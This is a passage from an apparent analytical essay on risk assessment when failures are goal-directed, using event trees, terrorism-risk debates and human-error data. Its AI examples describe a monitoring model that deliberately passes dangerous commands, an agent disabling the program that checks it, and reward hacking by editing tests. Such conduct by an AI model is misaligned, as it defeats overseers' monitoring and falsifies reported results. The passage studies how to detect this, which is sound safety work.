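The number of high-stakes opportunities limits how much selectivity can increase the loss. If a deviation could lose 1,000 units on only one task a year, a perfectly selective system with 100 deviations would have to make the other 99 on low-stakes tasks. The loss would be 1,099 units, compared with about 100 if the deviations were random. That is an elevenfold difference, far smaller than a 900-fold one.

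An analyst can also calculate an upper limit on the underestimate without knowing anything about the component. No deviation can do more harm than the worst one, so the true loss is at most the product of the averages multiplied by the ratio of the greatest harm to the mean harm. In the main example, this ratio is 1,000 / 1.1, or about 909.

The error can reach this limit only if deviations are rare enough to fit entirely on the costly tasks. Suppose a worse system deviates 10,000 times a year, or on 1% of its tasks. At most 100 of these deviations can be costly, so the largest possible loss is 100,000 + 9,900 = 109,900 units. The random figure is 11,000, so multiplying the averages is wrong by a factor of ten at most. If developers then reduce the deviation rate a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, the random figure also falls a hundredfold, but the largest possible loss falls only to 100,000.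 The better test result would therefore reflect very little reduction in loss if the remaining deviations were the deliberate ones.

Selectivity changes a risk estimate little when the stakes are similar across tasks. If a deviation causes 1 unit of harm on half the tasks and 2 on the other half, 100 random deviations cause 150 units and 100 perfectly selective ones cause 200. An analyst who multiplied the average deviation rate by the average harm would be off by at most a third, whichever tasks the component deviated on. A system that only sorts parking fines is probably close to this case, but one that also has occasional access to the payment system is not.

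The covariance can also be negative. Employees in the wallet experiment were more careful with fuller wallets, and a component that behaved this way would do less harm than its average rate suggests. But in the main example, a negative covariance can only reduce the loss from 110 units to 100, because 100 deviations cause at least that much loss, while a positive covariance can raise it to 100,000. An analyst who doesn't know the sign of the covariance therefore can't assume that the two possibilities cancel out.

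### The two-step tree again

In the simplest event tree, 0.01 initiating events a year times a failure probability of 0.001 gave 0.00001 accidents a year. If the safeguard is instead a component with an aim of its own, and it withholds protection exactly when the demand is real, every initiating event leads to an accident. The accident frequency rises from 0.00001 to 0.01 a year, or from once in 100,000 years to once a century.

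The measured failure rate could still be accurate as an average. Say the safeguard receives ten calls a year, nearly all of them tests or false alarms. Over a century that is 1,000 calls, about one of them real. If the safeguard fails on the real call and works on the other 999, it has failed once in 1,000 calls, which is the same 0.001 that the analyst wrote on the branch.

Partial selectivity has a large effect here too. Let s be the probability that the safeguard deliberately withholds protection from a real demand, and suppose that it otherwise fails at random with probability 0.001. The accident frequency is

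0.01 × (s + (1 − s) × 0.001).

If s is 0.001, equal to the random failure rate, the accident frequency doubles. If s is 0.01, it rises elevenfold, to 0.00011 a year. Improving the hardware would then barely reduce the frequency, since even a safeguard with no random faults would have an accident frequency of 0.0001 a year.

Accidents can't happen more often than initiating events, so their frequency can't exceed 0.01 a year, however large s is. This limit depends on the initiating events having a cause outside the component.

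### Making an opportunity and choosing the moment

If thieves try the warehouse door once a century on average, the bribed watchman can let them in only once a century. But if he has their telephone number, he can invite them. The 0.01 in the tree was the rate at which thieves came of their own accord, so it is no longer a reliable guide to how often they will come. An AI agent that can run commands on a company's servers and switch off the program that checks those commands may be in a similar position, because it can start the accident itself.

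A component that can choose when to fail can also defeat safeguards it doesn't control. Suppose the warehouse has a second guard, who is honest and always stops thieves, but takes one night off a year. If thieves come at random, the watchman's treachery leads to a theft only when they arrive on that night, which has a frequency of 0.01 × 1/365, or about once in 36,500 years. If the watchman invites them for the night when his colleague is away, the theft happens within a year. The second guard is equally reliable in both cases, but in the second case the watchman makes the thieves' arrival coincide with the guard's absence.

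Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe the same problem with an attacker whose chance of success varies from day to day. The attacker acts only when the chance reaches a threshold, and a more patient attacker sets a higher threshold. Suppose the chance on any day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An attack on a random day succeeds half the time. An attacker who waits for a chance of at least 0.9 succeeds 95% of the time and waits about ten days on average. With a threshold of 0.99, the success rate is 99.5% and the average wait is about 100 days. So an analyst needs to know how patient the attacker is before assigning a probability of success to the branch, and can't learn this by inspecting the defences.

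Accident frequency still equals f × P(F | I) in all these cases, but f now depends on P(F | I), so different people can't measure the two separately. The watchman telephones the thieves because he expects the theft to succeed. If the second guard gave up his night off, the watchman might never call, and this change to a safeguard would then lower f.

### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

Security analysts have a standard formula with the same weakness:

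risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Their product is the probability from the two-step tree multiplied by the harm. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, calls this product "a widely used approach" on its training page *Definition of Risk*. Riedman (2026), in *New risk assessment model*, describes it as standard across security and emergency management, although he thinks there is a better way.

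*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) examines methods based on this formula that US agencies used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. One of its main criticisms is that the formula ignores correlations among its three factors. Cox also objected that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the resulting risks don't add up properly across targets, and that an agency can't determine from the scores how best to divide its budget. In a later reply to a critic, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) adds that ignoring the correlations can reverse the ranking of targets.

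To see how a ranking can reverse, suppose that an office building and a stadium are equally likely to be attacked. The office building is the same every day. The stadium holds a match one day in ten, with the gates open and the stands full, and is locked and almost empty the rest of the time.

| Target | Chance that an attack succeeds | Loss if it succeeds | Expected loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
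| Office building | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Stadium, match day | 0.8 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Stadium, other days | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

Over the whole year, the stadium's average vulnerability is 0.17 and its average consequence is 109. Their product is 18.5, so the formula ranks the office building well above the stadium. But an attack on a random day has an expected loss of 0.1 × 800 + 0.9 × 1, or about 81, which puts the stadium first. The difference of 62 is the covariance between vulnerability and consequence. It arises because the gates are open on the same days the stands are full, whatever the attacker intends. If the attacker also chooses the day, threat becomes correlated with vulnerability and consequence, and the expected loss rises to 800.

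An analyst could repair much of this by treating match days and other days as separate targets, each with its own threat. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted that, in principle, analysts could make such a repair by estimating conditional probabilities that capture how the factors depend on one another, and then multiplying them. But it concluded that the product was not an adequate tool for calculating terrorism risk, partly because of feedbacks, in which a choice that affects one factor changes the others. If the stadium searches every bag on match days, its vulnerability falls, but attackers may turn to the office building, where the analyst had assumed a fixed threat.

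*Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) cites Cox's criticisms and extends similar reasoning from terrorism to computer security, where an intelligent opponent also adapts to the defences. Natural hazards don't adapt in this way, since strengthening the buildings in one city doesn't make an earthquake more likely in another. The National Research Council judged the department's natural hazard models to be near the state of the art, although they use the same product of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

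## Do random faults also cluster where the stakes are high?

Natural hazards can make safeguards fail when a failure does the most harm, even though they don't adapt to defences. An earthquake may break both a coolant pipe and the pump that should replace the lost water. The pump fails more often in accidents than on a test bench, even though it has no goal. So a failure rate that rises with the stakes doesn't necessarily mean that a component is goal-directed.

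### One cause, two failures

In the simplest event tree, there were 0.01 initiating events a year and the safeguard failed once in 1,000 demands. Suppose that earthquakes cause one in twenty of the initiating events, and that an earthquake strong enough to do this also disables the safeguard one time in five. Then

P(F | I) = 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.01095,

which is eleven times the test figure. Earthquakes account for nearly all of it, although 95% of the initiating events have other causes. An analyst who thinks of earthquakes can fix this by giving them a tree of their own, with a higher failure probability on the branch.

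The same kind of cause can disable two safeguards at once, and nuclear engineers have good records of how often this happens. They look at every event in which at least one of a group of similar components failed, and calculate the share in which several failed together from one cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts this share at 1.07% for pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start. The share is 1.52% for failures due to design, 1.94% for those due to human error, and 3.47% for those due to the environment, such as heat, smoke or debris.

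Even a one per cent share means that the pumps fail together far more often than independent pumps would. Suppose a plant calls on a pair of pumps a million times, and each pump fails once in 1,000 calls. If the pumps were independent, both would fail on about one call. With the measured share, the same 2,000 pump failures include about 21 calls on which both fail, and if the environment caused all the failures, there would be about 67. Failures matter most on these calls, because when only one pump fails, the other does the job.

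Strainers, which keep debris out of the water supply, are more prone to failing together. Before adding the records for particular strainers, Ma and colleagues start with an average share of joint failures two to three times that for components in general. This is plausible because dirty water can clog every strainer it passes through.

Common-cause failures in US plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues warn that this decline will make the shares harder to estimate.

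### Operators in an unfamiliar emergency

People make more mistakes in emergencies, partly because they have had so little practice at them. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, gives analysts starting values for the probability that a plant operator makes an error:

| Situation | Wrong decision | Error in carrying out an action |
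|---|---|---|
| Routine and well practised | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Trained for, but infrequent | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Unfamiliar and rarely performed | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| Extremely rare, such as the Fukushima accident | 0.3 | 0.35 |

If an analyst measured the rate of decision errors in routine work and applied it to an accident like Fukushima, the estimate would be 300 times too low. In the example with a million tasks a year, a component that was 300 times as likely to deviate on high-stakes tasks as on low-stakes ones would cause a loss of about 3,000 units instead of 110. Not knowing what to do would be enough to produce this, even without a conflicting aim.

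Stress seems to matter less than unfamiliarity, though the evidence is poor. In the same tables, time pressure multiplies the probability of a wrong decision by 1.15, of failing to notice or understand something by 2, and of carrying out an action incorrectly by 3. Emotional stress multiplies each of these probabilities by 1.2, but NRC uses 1.2 as a placeholder when studies show that a condition harms performance but not how many more errors it causes.

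Older methods gave stress more weight. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, trace the numbers in SPAR-H, an earlier method for the same purpose. SPAR-H multiplies the probability of error by 2 under high stress and by 5 under extreme stress, so the probability of misdiagnosing a problem rises from 0.01 to 0.02 or 0.05. In THERP, the 1983 handbook that supplied many of SPAR-H's numbers, the probability of misdiagnosis under extreme stress is 0.25, five times the SPAR-H figure. According to the handbook, there were few data because experiments that put people under extreme stress are difficult to run and ethically doubtful.

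### Conditions that tests rarely contain

A conventional program isn't affected by fatigue or fear, and given the same input in the same state it will normally do the same thing. How often it fails therefore depends on which inputs it receives. A backup copy of the program gives little protection, because it will fail on the same input. Ma and colleagues list the joint failure of redundant software as a separate common-cause failure, and the NRC has asked Idaho National Laboratory to find out whether operating records can be used to estimate how often it happens. Two copies of one monitoring model would also tend to fail on the same inputs.

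For learned models, the measured failure rate also depends on the mix of test cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The same system would score 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with 100 cats and 900 dogs. For Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the correct figure is 90.7%.

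Emergencies change the mix of inputs in the same way. Suppose a model that detects obstacles on a railway line misses one in 1,000 in clear weather and one in 10 in fog, and that one test image in 1,000 shows fog. Its average miss rate in testing is about 0.0011. If half of all near-collisions happen in fog, its miss rate in near-collisions is about 0.05, or 46 times higher. The rate is higher because fog makes collisions more likely and obstacles harder to recognise, not because being close to a collision affects the model's accuracy.

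Wiesbrock's solution is to build test sets in which each condition appears as often as it does where the system will be used. This gives the right average but includes very few images of rare conditions. A representative test of 10,000 railway images would include about ten in fog, and the model would miss perhaps one of them. An analyst who needs the miss rate in near-collisions has to collect many more foggy images and then weight the results.

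### When high stakes bring extra care

High stakes can also make errors less likely, especially when people have time to think. According to Boring and Blackman, THERP put the probability of misdiagnosing an abnormal event at 1 in the first minute, 0.1 within 20 minutes, 0.01 within 30 minutes, 0.001 within an hour and 0.0001 within a day. SPAR-H therefore cuts the usual error probability to a tenth when operators have extra time, and to as little as a hundredth when they have plenty. A dangerous fault that develops over a day may cause fewer misdiagnoses than a trivial one that must be diagnosed within 20 minutes.

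Plants can also save their checks for the work that matters most. In the NRC's tables, leaving out peer checks or supervision makes operators ten times as likely to miss a signal or botch an action. So if a plant requires a second person to watch when someone works on the emergency cooling, but not when someone changes a light bulb, errors may be ten times less likely where the stakes are high. (The size of the benefit is uncertain. Another row of the tables, on staffing, gives a missing peer check a multiplier of only 1.1, which is a placeholder for effects that nobody has measured.)

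A tenfold improvement on the accident branch of the simplest tree would reduce accidents from one in 100,000 years to one in a million.

An emergency can leave operators without enough time or the usual checks. When they rush and stop checking their own work, the NRC's tables again multiply the estimated rates of missed signals and botched actions by ten. An analyst who credits a plant with careful checking therefore needs to know whether the checks would continue during an accident.

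### Choosing the option that looks best

A system that optimises is a harder case because it makes choices, but its mistakes can cluster where the stakes are high even if its only aim is the one its developers gave it.

Suppose a planning program gives each of ten plans a score and carries out the plan with the highest. All ten plans are in fact equally good. Each score differs from the true value by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so no plan's score is too high or too low on average. But the program picks the plan with the largest error. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one error is below x, and φ(x) the matching density. The probability that all ten are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰, so the largest error has density 10φ(x)Φ(x)⁹, and its mean is

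∫ x · 10φ(x)Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54.

On average, the chosen plan is therefore 1.54 standard deviations worse than its score suggests. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The effect grows with the number of options, reaching about two standard deviations for 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The average disappointment is smaller when the options really differ in value, because the option chosen is then often the best one. With three equally good options, it is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which fixes a simulation error that had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

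The program would make its worst mistakes where the stakes are high if its scores were least reliable for high-stakes plans. Suppose that one of the ten plans is unusual, so its error has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. The program now picks it about 31% of the time instead of 10%, and when it does, the score is about 3.3 too high on average. Unusual plans may well be the ones that could do the most harm, for instance if one involves shutting down a system that nobody has shut down before.

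Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about the plan and combine it with prior expectations. If the true values of plans vary around a known average with a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary plan's score should move halfway back to that average, and the unusual plan's score nine-tenths of the way. An unusual plan that scored 4 above average then counts as 0.4 above, less than an ordinary plan that scored 1 above and counts as 0.5. This works well if we know how unreliable each score is, but for an unusual plan that is probably also hard to estimate.

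### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means that a model gets a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring, without doing what the score was supposed to measure. For example, a coding model scored by how many tests its program passes might edit the tests so that they always pass.

Training can produce this much as the planning program picks overrated plans. It strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that scores better than it deserves. The program's errors were random, though, so a plan it overrated today might get a fair score tomorrow. A fault in training's scoring stays until someone fixes it, so training can reward the same trick thousands of times. By the end, the model may edit tests out of habit, without representing why this once scored well.

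A model may also understand how the scoring works and look for faults in it. If it edits the tests only because this raises its score, the deviation is goal-directed, and the goal is a higher score. Whether these deviations happen where people could get hurt depends on where the scoring is easiest to fool. That may be on long, unusual tasks whose results are hard to check.

### Changing only the payoff

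Accident records can't easily separate these cases, because an emergency changes many things at once. It brings smoke, haste and unfamiliar inputs, and it may also bring a larger payoff. An experimenter can separate them by keeping the situation the same and changing only what the component would gain. Write D for a deviation and s for everything about the situation except the payoff. The quantity to measure is

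P(D | s, high payoff) − P(D | s, low payoff).

This difference is zero for a random fault. The railway model in fog misses just as many obstacles whether or not a miss would benefit it. For a selective component, the difference is positive if one payoff is above its threshold and the other is below.

For instance, a company could show its monitoring model the same 10,000 dangerous commands twice, changing only whether letting them through would serve the aim the company suspects the model of having. Chance could plausibly explain 10 misses the first time and 12 the second, but not 10 and then 60.

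The experimenter can also keep the payoff the same and change whether the act can affect the outcome. Suppose the warehouse owner tells the watchman that the door now leads to a bricked-up passage. A watchman who left it unlocked because he was forgetful will probably keep forgetting, but one who was selling thieves access no longer has a reason to leave it unlocked. Similarly, the company could tell the monitoring model that another system has already blocked the command and that the model's verdict will only be logged.

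In this version, the experimenter doesn't need to know the component's aim, because an act that changes nothing serves no aim that depends on the outcome. Changing the payoff requires the experimenter to guess the aim. An experimenter who offers money to a watchman who wants revenge, for example, will find nothing.

The experimenter also has to be careful about which payoff to change when testing an optimiser. The planning program is built to switch to a different plan if that plan's score rises, so to find a hidden aim, the experimenter must keep the assigned scores fixed and change only the payoff for the hidden aim. To test for reward hacking, the experimenter could tell the model that nobody will score this piece of work. The model should then stop editing tests if it was doing so for the score, but continue if it was doing so out of habit.

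### Where the test gives no clear answer

Changing the payoff often unavoidably changes other things too. A person who learns that a mistake would be a disaster may become nervous and make more mistakes, or take more care and make fewer. A language model learns about the payoff from text, and the extra text may be unfamiliar or distracting. One way to check whether the payoff caused the extra failures is to raise the harm without raising the payoff. A nervous operator should still make more mistakes, but a bribed one has no new reason to deviate. Another check, for a language model, is to add text of the same length and tone that leaves the payoff unchanged.

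Removing the influence of an act has a similar problem, because people may stop trying when their work makes no difference. The watchman may forget a door to a bricked-up passage more often than one that leads somewhere. This carelessness raises the failure rate, while treachery would make it fall, so a fall is better evidence of an aim than a rise is of its absence. But if the watchman is both treacherous and careless, the two effects may cancel out.

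A component with a conflicting aim may also show no response at all, so a clear response is much more informative than no response. With a 90% chance of success, the watchman's threshold was about $11,000. He would seem perfectly honest in an experiment that offered him $1,000 and then $10,000, and he would open the door every time in one that offered $20,000 and then $50,000. Only offers on either side of the threshold would show that he was selective. He might also disbelieve the offer, suspect a trap, or wait for something better.

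A component whose failures clearly respond to consequences is not always hostile to its task. In the NRC's tables, the chance that operators fail to carry out an action doubles if they are reluctant because it could cost money or injure someone. The tables give a 0.14 probability of a wrong decision when one goal blocks another. An operator who delays flooding a reactor with seawater because it would ruin the plant is responding to consequences, and might well act at once if the reactor were already scrap. That delay is goal-directed by the definition used here, although the operator may believe that saving the plant is part of the job.

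## What happened when analysts put terrorists into event trees?

Terrorists are a simpler case than a reluctant plant operator because they clearly intend harm. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security modeled their decisions in an event tree, giving each branch a probability, as an engineer would for the failure of a pump or valve. Risk analysts argued for the next five years about whether this made sense.

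### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

A 2004 presidential directive called for an assessment of the threat from biological weapons every two years, to help the government decide which defences to pay for. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) reports that the Department of Homeland Security compared three methods in early 2005 and chose probabilistic risk assessment.

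The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) describes the tree's 17 stages, which roughly follow the order of an attack. The first stage was how often a group would try to attack. The group then picked one of eight types of target and one of 28 biological agents, and later stages covered obtaining, preparing, moving and releasing the agent. At five stages, the authorities had a chance to detect or stop the attack. In theory the tree for one agent could have about 350 million paths, although the largest the department reported had 192,928. The main product was a ranking of the 28 agents by expected deaths.

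The department said it based its approach on studies of nuclear reactor safety, and it treated people much as those studies treated equipment. It modeled every decision by the terrorists or the government as a random event. Experts supplied the probabilities, which could depend on what had happened at earlier stages. A group's choice of target was therefore random too, though the probabilities could differ for each kind of group.

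### The National Research Council's objections

The department asked the National Research Council to review the assessment. The Council's committee reported in 2008, two years before the Council's wider review of the department's risk methods, and found mathematical errors and needless complexity. The department had also divided all its risk figures by an unpublished constant, so readers could compare the risks of two agents but not tell how many deaths to expect from either.

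The committee's main objection was that the assessment treated terrorists' choices as random. The National Research Council argued that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Experts base their probabilities on past events, but terrorists look ahead and adjust their tactics to the weaknesses they see. The tree also allowed a group to attack several times without changing the probabilities, although the committee thought that everything in the tree would change after the first attack. It advised the department not to use the assessment until these faults were corrected.

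A heading in the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes event trees as insufficient when used alone. The council's committee wanted the department to try models of an intelligent adversary alongside event trees, but did not ask it to abandon them.

The Department of Homeland Security publicly promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", but it also prepared a technical rebuttal. The rebuttal's attachments include a summary by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt of a poll of risk and decision analysts. Both men then helped write the 2010 defence. Gerald Brown and Tony Cox, who attacked that defence, had served on the Council's committee, so neither side was neutral.

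### The case for putting probabilities on terrorists

The defenders regard a probability as a statement of belief. Intelligence analysts already state their beliefs, but in words, and Ezell and colleagues give an example of how badly this can go. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". State Department staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds he had in mind, and he said 65 to 35 in favour. The staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his co-authors, whose odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. They had all agreed on the wording without agreeing on the forecast. If they had used numbers, they would at least have noticed that they disagreed.

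The defenders also answered the objection that terrorists adapt. They wrote that all probabilities are conditional on what we currently know, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorists and natural or engineered systems. Analysts can estimate the chance of an attack given today's defences. If the government then equips airliners against shoulder-fired missiles, analysts can make a new estimate that allows for terrorists giving up on missiles. Ezell and colleagues add that the first estimate may be worth showing beside the second, because it is almost impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, let alone changed their plans.

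As mathematics, this is right. A branch can depend on everything that came before it, and that includes the defences.

The defenders could also reply to the Council that a model whose output is the probability of an attack needs inputs of its own, such as what the terrorists want, what they can do, what they know, and how they weigh a spectacular attack against a reliable one. Someone has to estimate these, probably the same intelligence analysts whose probabilities the Council distrusted. A model can also turn a small error into a large one. Suppose analysts think one target is worth 50 to a group and another is worth 49. A model in which the group always picks the better target predicts with certainty that it will attack the first, whereas an expert who knew how rough the figures were would say the chances were about even.

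Ezell and colleagues argued for using several methods to represent attackers and defenders. They listed four, said that none was the "correct" one, and did not claim that event trees were always best.

### Two plans of attack

Brown and Cox replied in 2011 that terrorists do differ from engineered systems, because they can find things out before they act. In their main example, a terrorist can carry out either attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting them to 200,000 at either. The terrorist cares only about success, so he chooses the attack more likely to succeed.

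An analyst with these figures would expect attack B and defend only B. Expected deaths would then be 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000, compared with 120,000 if the defender split the protection.

Now suppose that the terrorist can learn in advance whether B will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and carries it out. With probability 0.4 he learns that it won't, and tries A instead. Compared with no defence, protecting only B now saves

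0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives,

and splitting the protection saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

Splitting is now better, because it also helps when the terrorist turns to A.

Brown and Cox also consider a terrorist who can check both plans and prefers A if both would work. He attempts A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and otherwise stays at home. These are the expected deaths in all three cases:

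| Defence | He can check neither plan | He can check B | He can check both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect only A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Protect only B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know what the terrorist can find out doesn't know which column applies. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. That defence is splitting, with at most 144,000 expected deaths.

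That caution adds 60,000 expected deaths if the terrorist turns out to be unable to check anything. If the only doubt is whether he can check B, protecting B alone is better on average when the chance that he can is below 62.5%, and splitting is better when it is above. The other side is therefore partly right, because a defender who wants to know whether the caution is worthwhile has to put a probability on what the terrorist can check.

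Research matters only if it could change which target the terrorist chooses. If B's chance would stay between 40% and 80%, and A's between 25% and 35%, B's would be higher whatever he learned, and the defender should protect only B.

When the terrorist can check both plans, he attacks 72% of the time instead of always, but every attack succeeds. Without any defences, expected deaths would be 720,000, the same as when he can check only B and more than the 600,000 when he has to guess. Brown and Cox, however, say that the defender's risk is lowest when the terrorist can check both plans, because he then sometimes gives up.

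The 60% in the example has the same flaw as a failure rate taken from a test bench, because it is B's chance of success on an arbitrary occasion. A terrorist who checks first attempts B only when it will work, so the probability of success given an attempt is 1. An analyst who correctly estimated a 0.6 chance that B is attempted, but kept 0.6 as its chance of success, would calculate a 0.36 probability of a successful attack when the true figure is 0.6. An event tree with a 1 on the success branch would be correct, and Brown and Cox accept that decision trees or game trees can represent what an attacker may learn. They object to asking an expert for the success probability without first working out what the attacker may learn.

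Their terrorist is also easier to defend against than he might be, because he ignores the defences, which limit the deaths but not his chance of success. If he aimed to cause deaths and could see the defences, he would respond to heavy protection at B by attacking A, where he could expect to kill 300,000 people instead of 60,000. Light protection at both would limit the expected deaths to 120,000, even if he could do no research at all.

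### Patience and past success

The standard formula for terrorism risk includes the probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs". This phrase is ambiguous when attackers wait for good odds, as Brown and Cox's patient attacker does. If two groups face identical defences but one is more patient, analysts need to put a different success probability on the same branch of the event tree for each group. The more patient group also attacks less often, so a long quiet spell could mean that the threat is low or that the attacker is waiting for better odds.

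Some evidence of this comes from Israel. *How Does Terrorism Risk Vary Across Space And Time*, which uses records of attacks from 1949 to 2004, finds that a long period without an attack signalled lower risk in most places but higher risk in important ones, such as regional and national capitals. Terrorists also tended to choose places near their own bases, an international border, or centres of government, as if weighing benefits against drawbacks. The pattern in the capitals is consistent with attackers being patient, but guards relaxing after a quiet year could also produce it.

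Records of past attacks can mislead in another way, because attackers decide whom to send where. Brown and Cox made up these figures to show how:

| | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B is about twice as easy as attack A for both kinds of attacker. A defender who saw only the bottom row would think that the country was four times as vulnerable to A, but A looks easy only because the elite nearly always chose it. If stronger defences against A pushed all of these attackers towards B, and their success rates there stayed the same, their successes would rise from 615 to about 1,030. The defender's figures accurately record what happened, but they can't be used to predict what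 will happen once the defences change.

Attackers might even use the defender's own estimates. Ezell and colleagues had suggested that experts could rank possible attacks by technical difficulty. Suppose they rank five, and a terrorist who sees the ranking avoids the two they think most likely, because the authorities will be ready, and the two they think least likely, because those may not work. He chooses the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because he saw it. If he instead trusts the experts and picks the attack they rate most likely to succeed, any ranking turns out to be correct. This seems the weakest of Brown and Cox's arguments in practice, since a government can keep its rankings secret, whereas the example with two plans doesn't depend on a leak.

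### The exchange of letters

Ezell and Andrew Collins answered in a letter to the journal, and Brown and Cox quote the letter in their rejoinder. Ezell said it was an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. For example, an analyst who has never seen the split between elite and ordinary attackers can't allow for it, however carefully he thinks about the enemy.

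Ezell also complained that "simple toy examples" didn't show that the alternatives would work on a real assessment. Brown and Cox answered that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the method goes wrong or by how much, which an agency needs to know when choosing between two imperfect methods. Neither side compared the methods on real attacks.

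The two sides came closest to real data when they argued about forecasting. Brown and Cox had cited Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on expert political judgement for the claim that experts forecast the behaviour of foreign leaders and fighters slightly worse than random guessing would. Ezell pointed to a US military programme for predicting international crises, whose own standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. In reply, Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the programme, which found that a naive model based mainly on the recent past could nearly meet those standards while missing every outbreak and every end of a conflict. For example, if war breaks out in two of 100 peaceful countries in a year, a model that always predicts continued peace is 98% accurate but misses both outbreaks.

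The dispute ended without agreement. Cambridge University Press reprinted the 2010 defence in a collection on homeland security in 2017.

### Where to put the guards

Modeling terrorists as chance events leads to different spending than modeling them as enemies. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out how to divide a limited budget among sites in each case. The best policy against chance is to concentrate money on the sites where it reduces harm most, while the best policy against an enemy is to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money among sites proportionally.

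Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of damage at a port or 80 at a railway station, and the defender has ten units of money to spend. Each unit of money prevents 6 units of damage at the port or 4 at the station. If a storm is equally likely to hit either, the defender should spend all ten units on the port. The storm would then do 40 units of damage at the port or 80 at the station, an average of 60.

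An enemy would attack the station and do 80. Against him, the defender should spend six units on the port and four on the station, which makes the damage 64 at both and leaves him nothing to gain by choosing. This costs only four units of extra damage on average if the danger turns out to be a storm, but it saves 16 if it turns out to be an enemy. (Dividing the money in proportion to the undefended damage would leave about 67 at the port.)

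The attacker in this example can strike anywhere and knows what each site is worth. If the attacker could reach only the port, the defender would have no reason to guard the station.

### Working out what the attacker will do

In one of the Council's suggested alternatives, the defender invests in protection, the attacker sees this and chooses an attack, and the defender responds with whatever the investment has made available. The analyst solves such a model backwards, finding the best response to each attack, then the attack that does best against those responses, and finally the investment that leaves the attacker the least attractive options. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, cite examples by Parnell and colleagues, who also drew decision trees for bioterrorism from the terrorist's side.

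Standard game theory solves these models by assuming that each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua think this is unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to hide that information. So they agree with Ezell's side that nobody has the inputs, and with the Council that an expert shouldn't simply supply the probability of an attack.

Their solution is for the defender to write down a range of possible values for everything she doesn't know about the attacker, draw one value from each range, and work out what an attacker with those values would do. She repeats this thousands of times. Her probability for each attack is the share of simulated attackers who choose it.

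In their example, the government decides whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. It thinks there are two kinds of terrorist. The first kind values a successful hijacking at between 50 and 100 and staying at home at between 0 and 50, and expects to succeed less than half the time if there are marshals. In 10,000 simulations, 84% of these terrorists attacked. The second kind is more doubtful about the value of a hijacking and thinks marshals are likely, and only 39% attacked. The government gives the first kind a probability of 0.8, so the overall probability of an attack is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75.

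The government scores the outcomes from 0 to 100. A successful hijacking scores 0 with marshals and 10 without them, and any other outcome scores 80 with marshals, because they are expensive, and 100 without. Hijackers succeed 10% of the time against marshals and 80% of the time otherwise. If q is the probability of an attack, the expected scores are

with marshals: 80 − 8q

without marshals: 100 − 72q.

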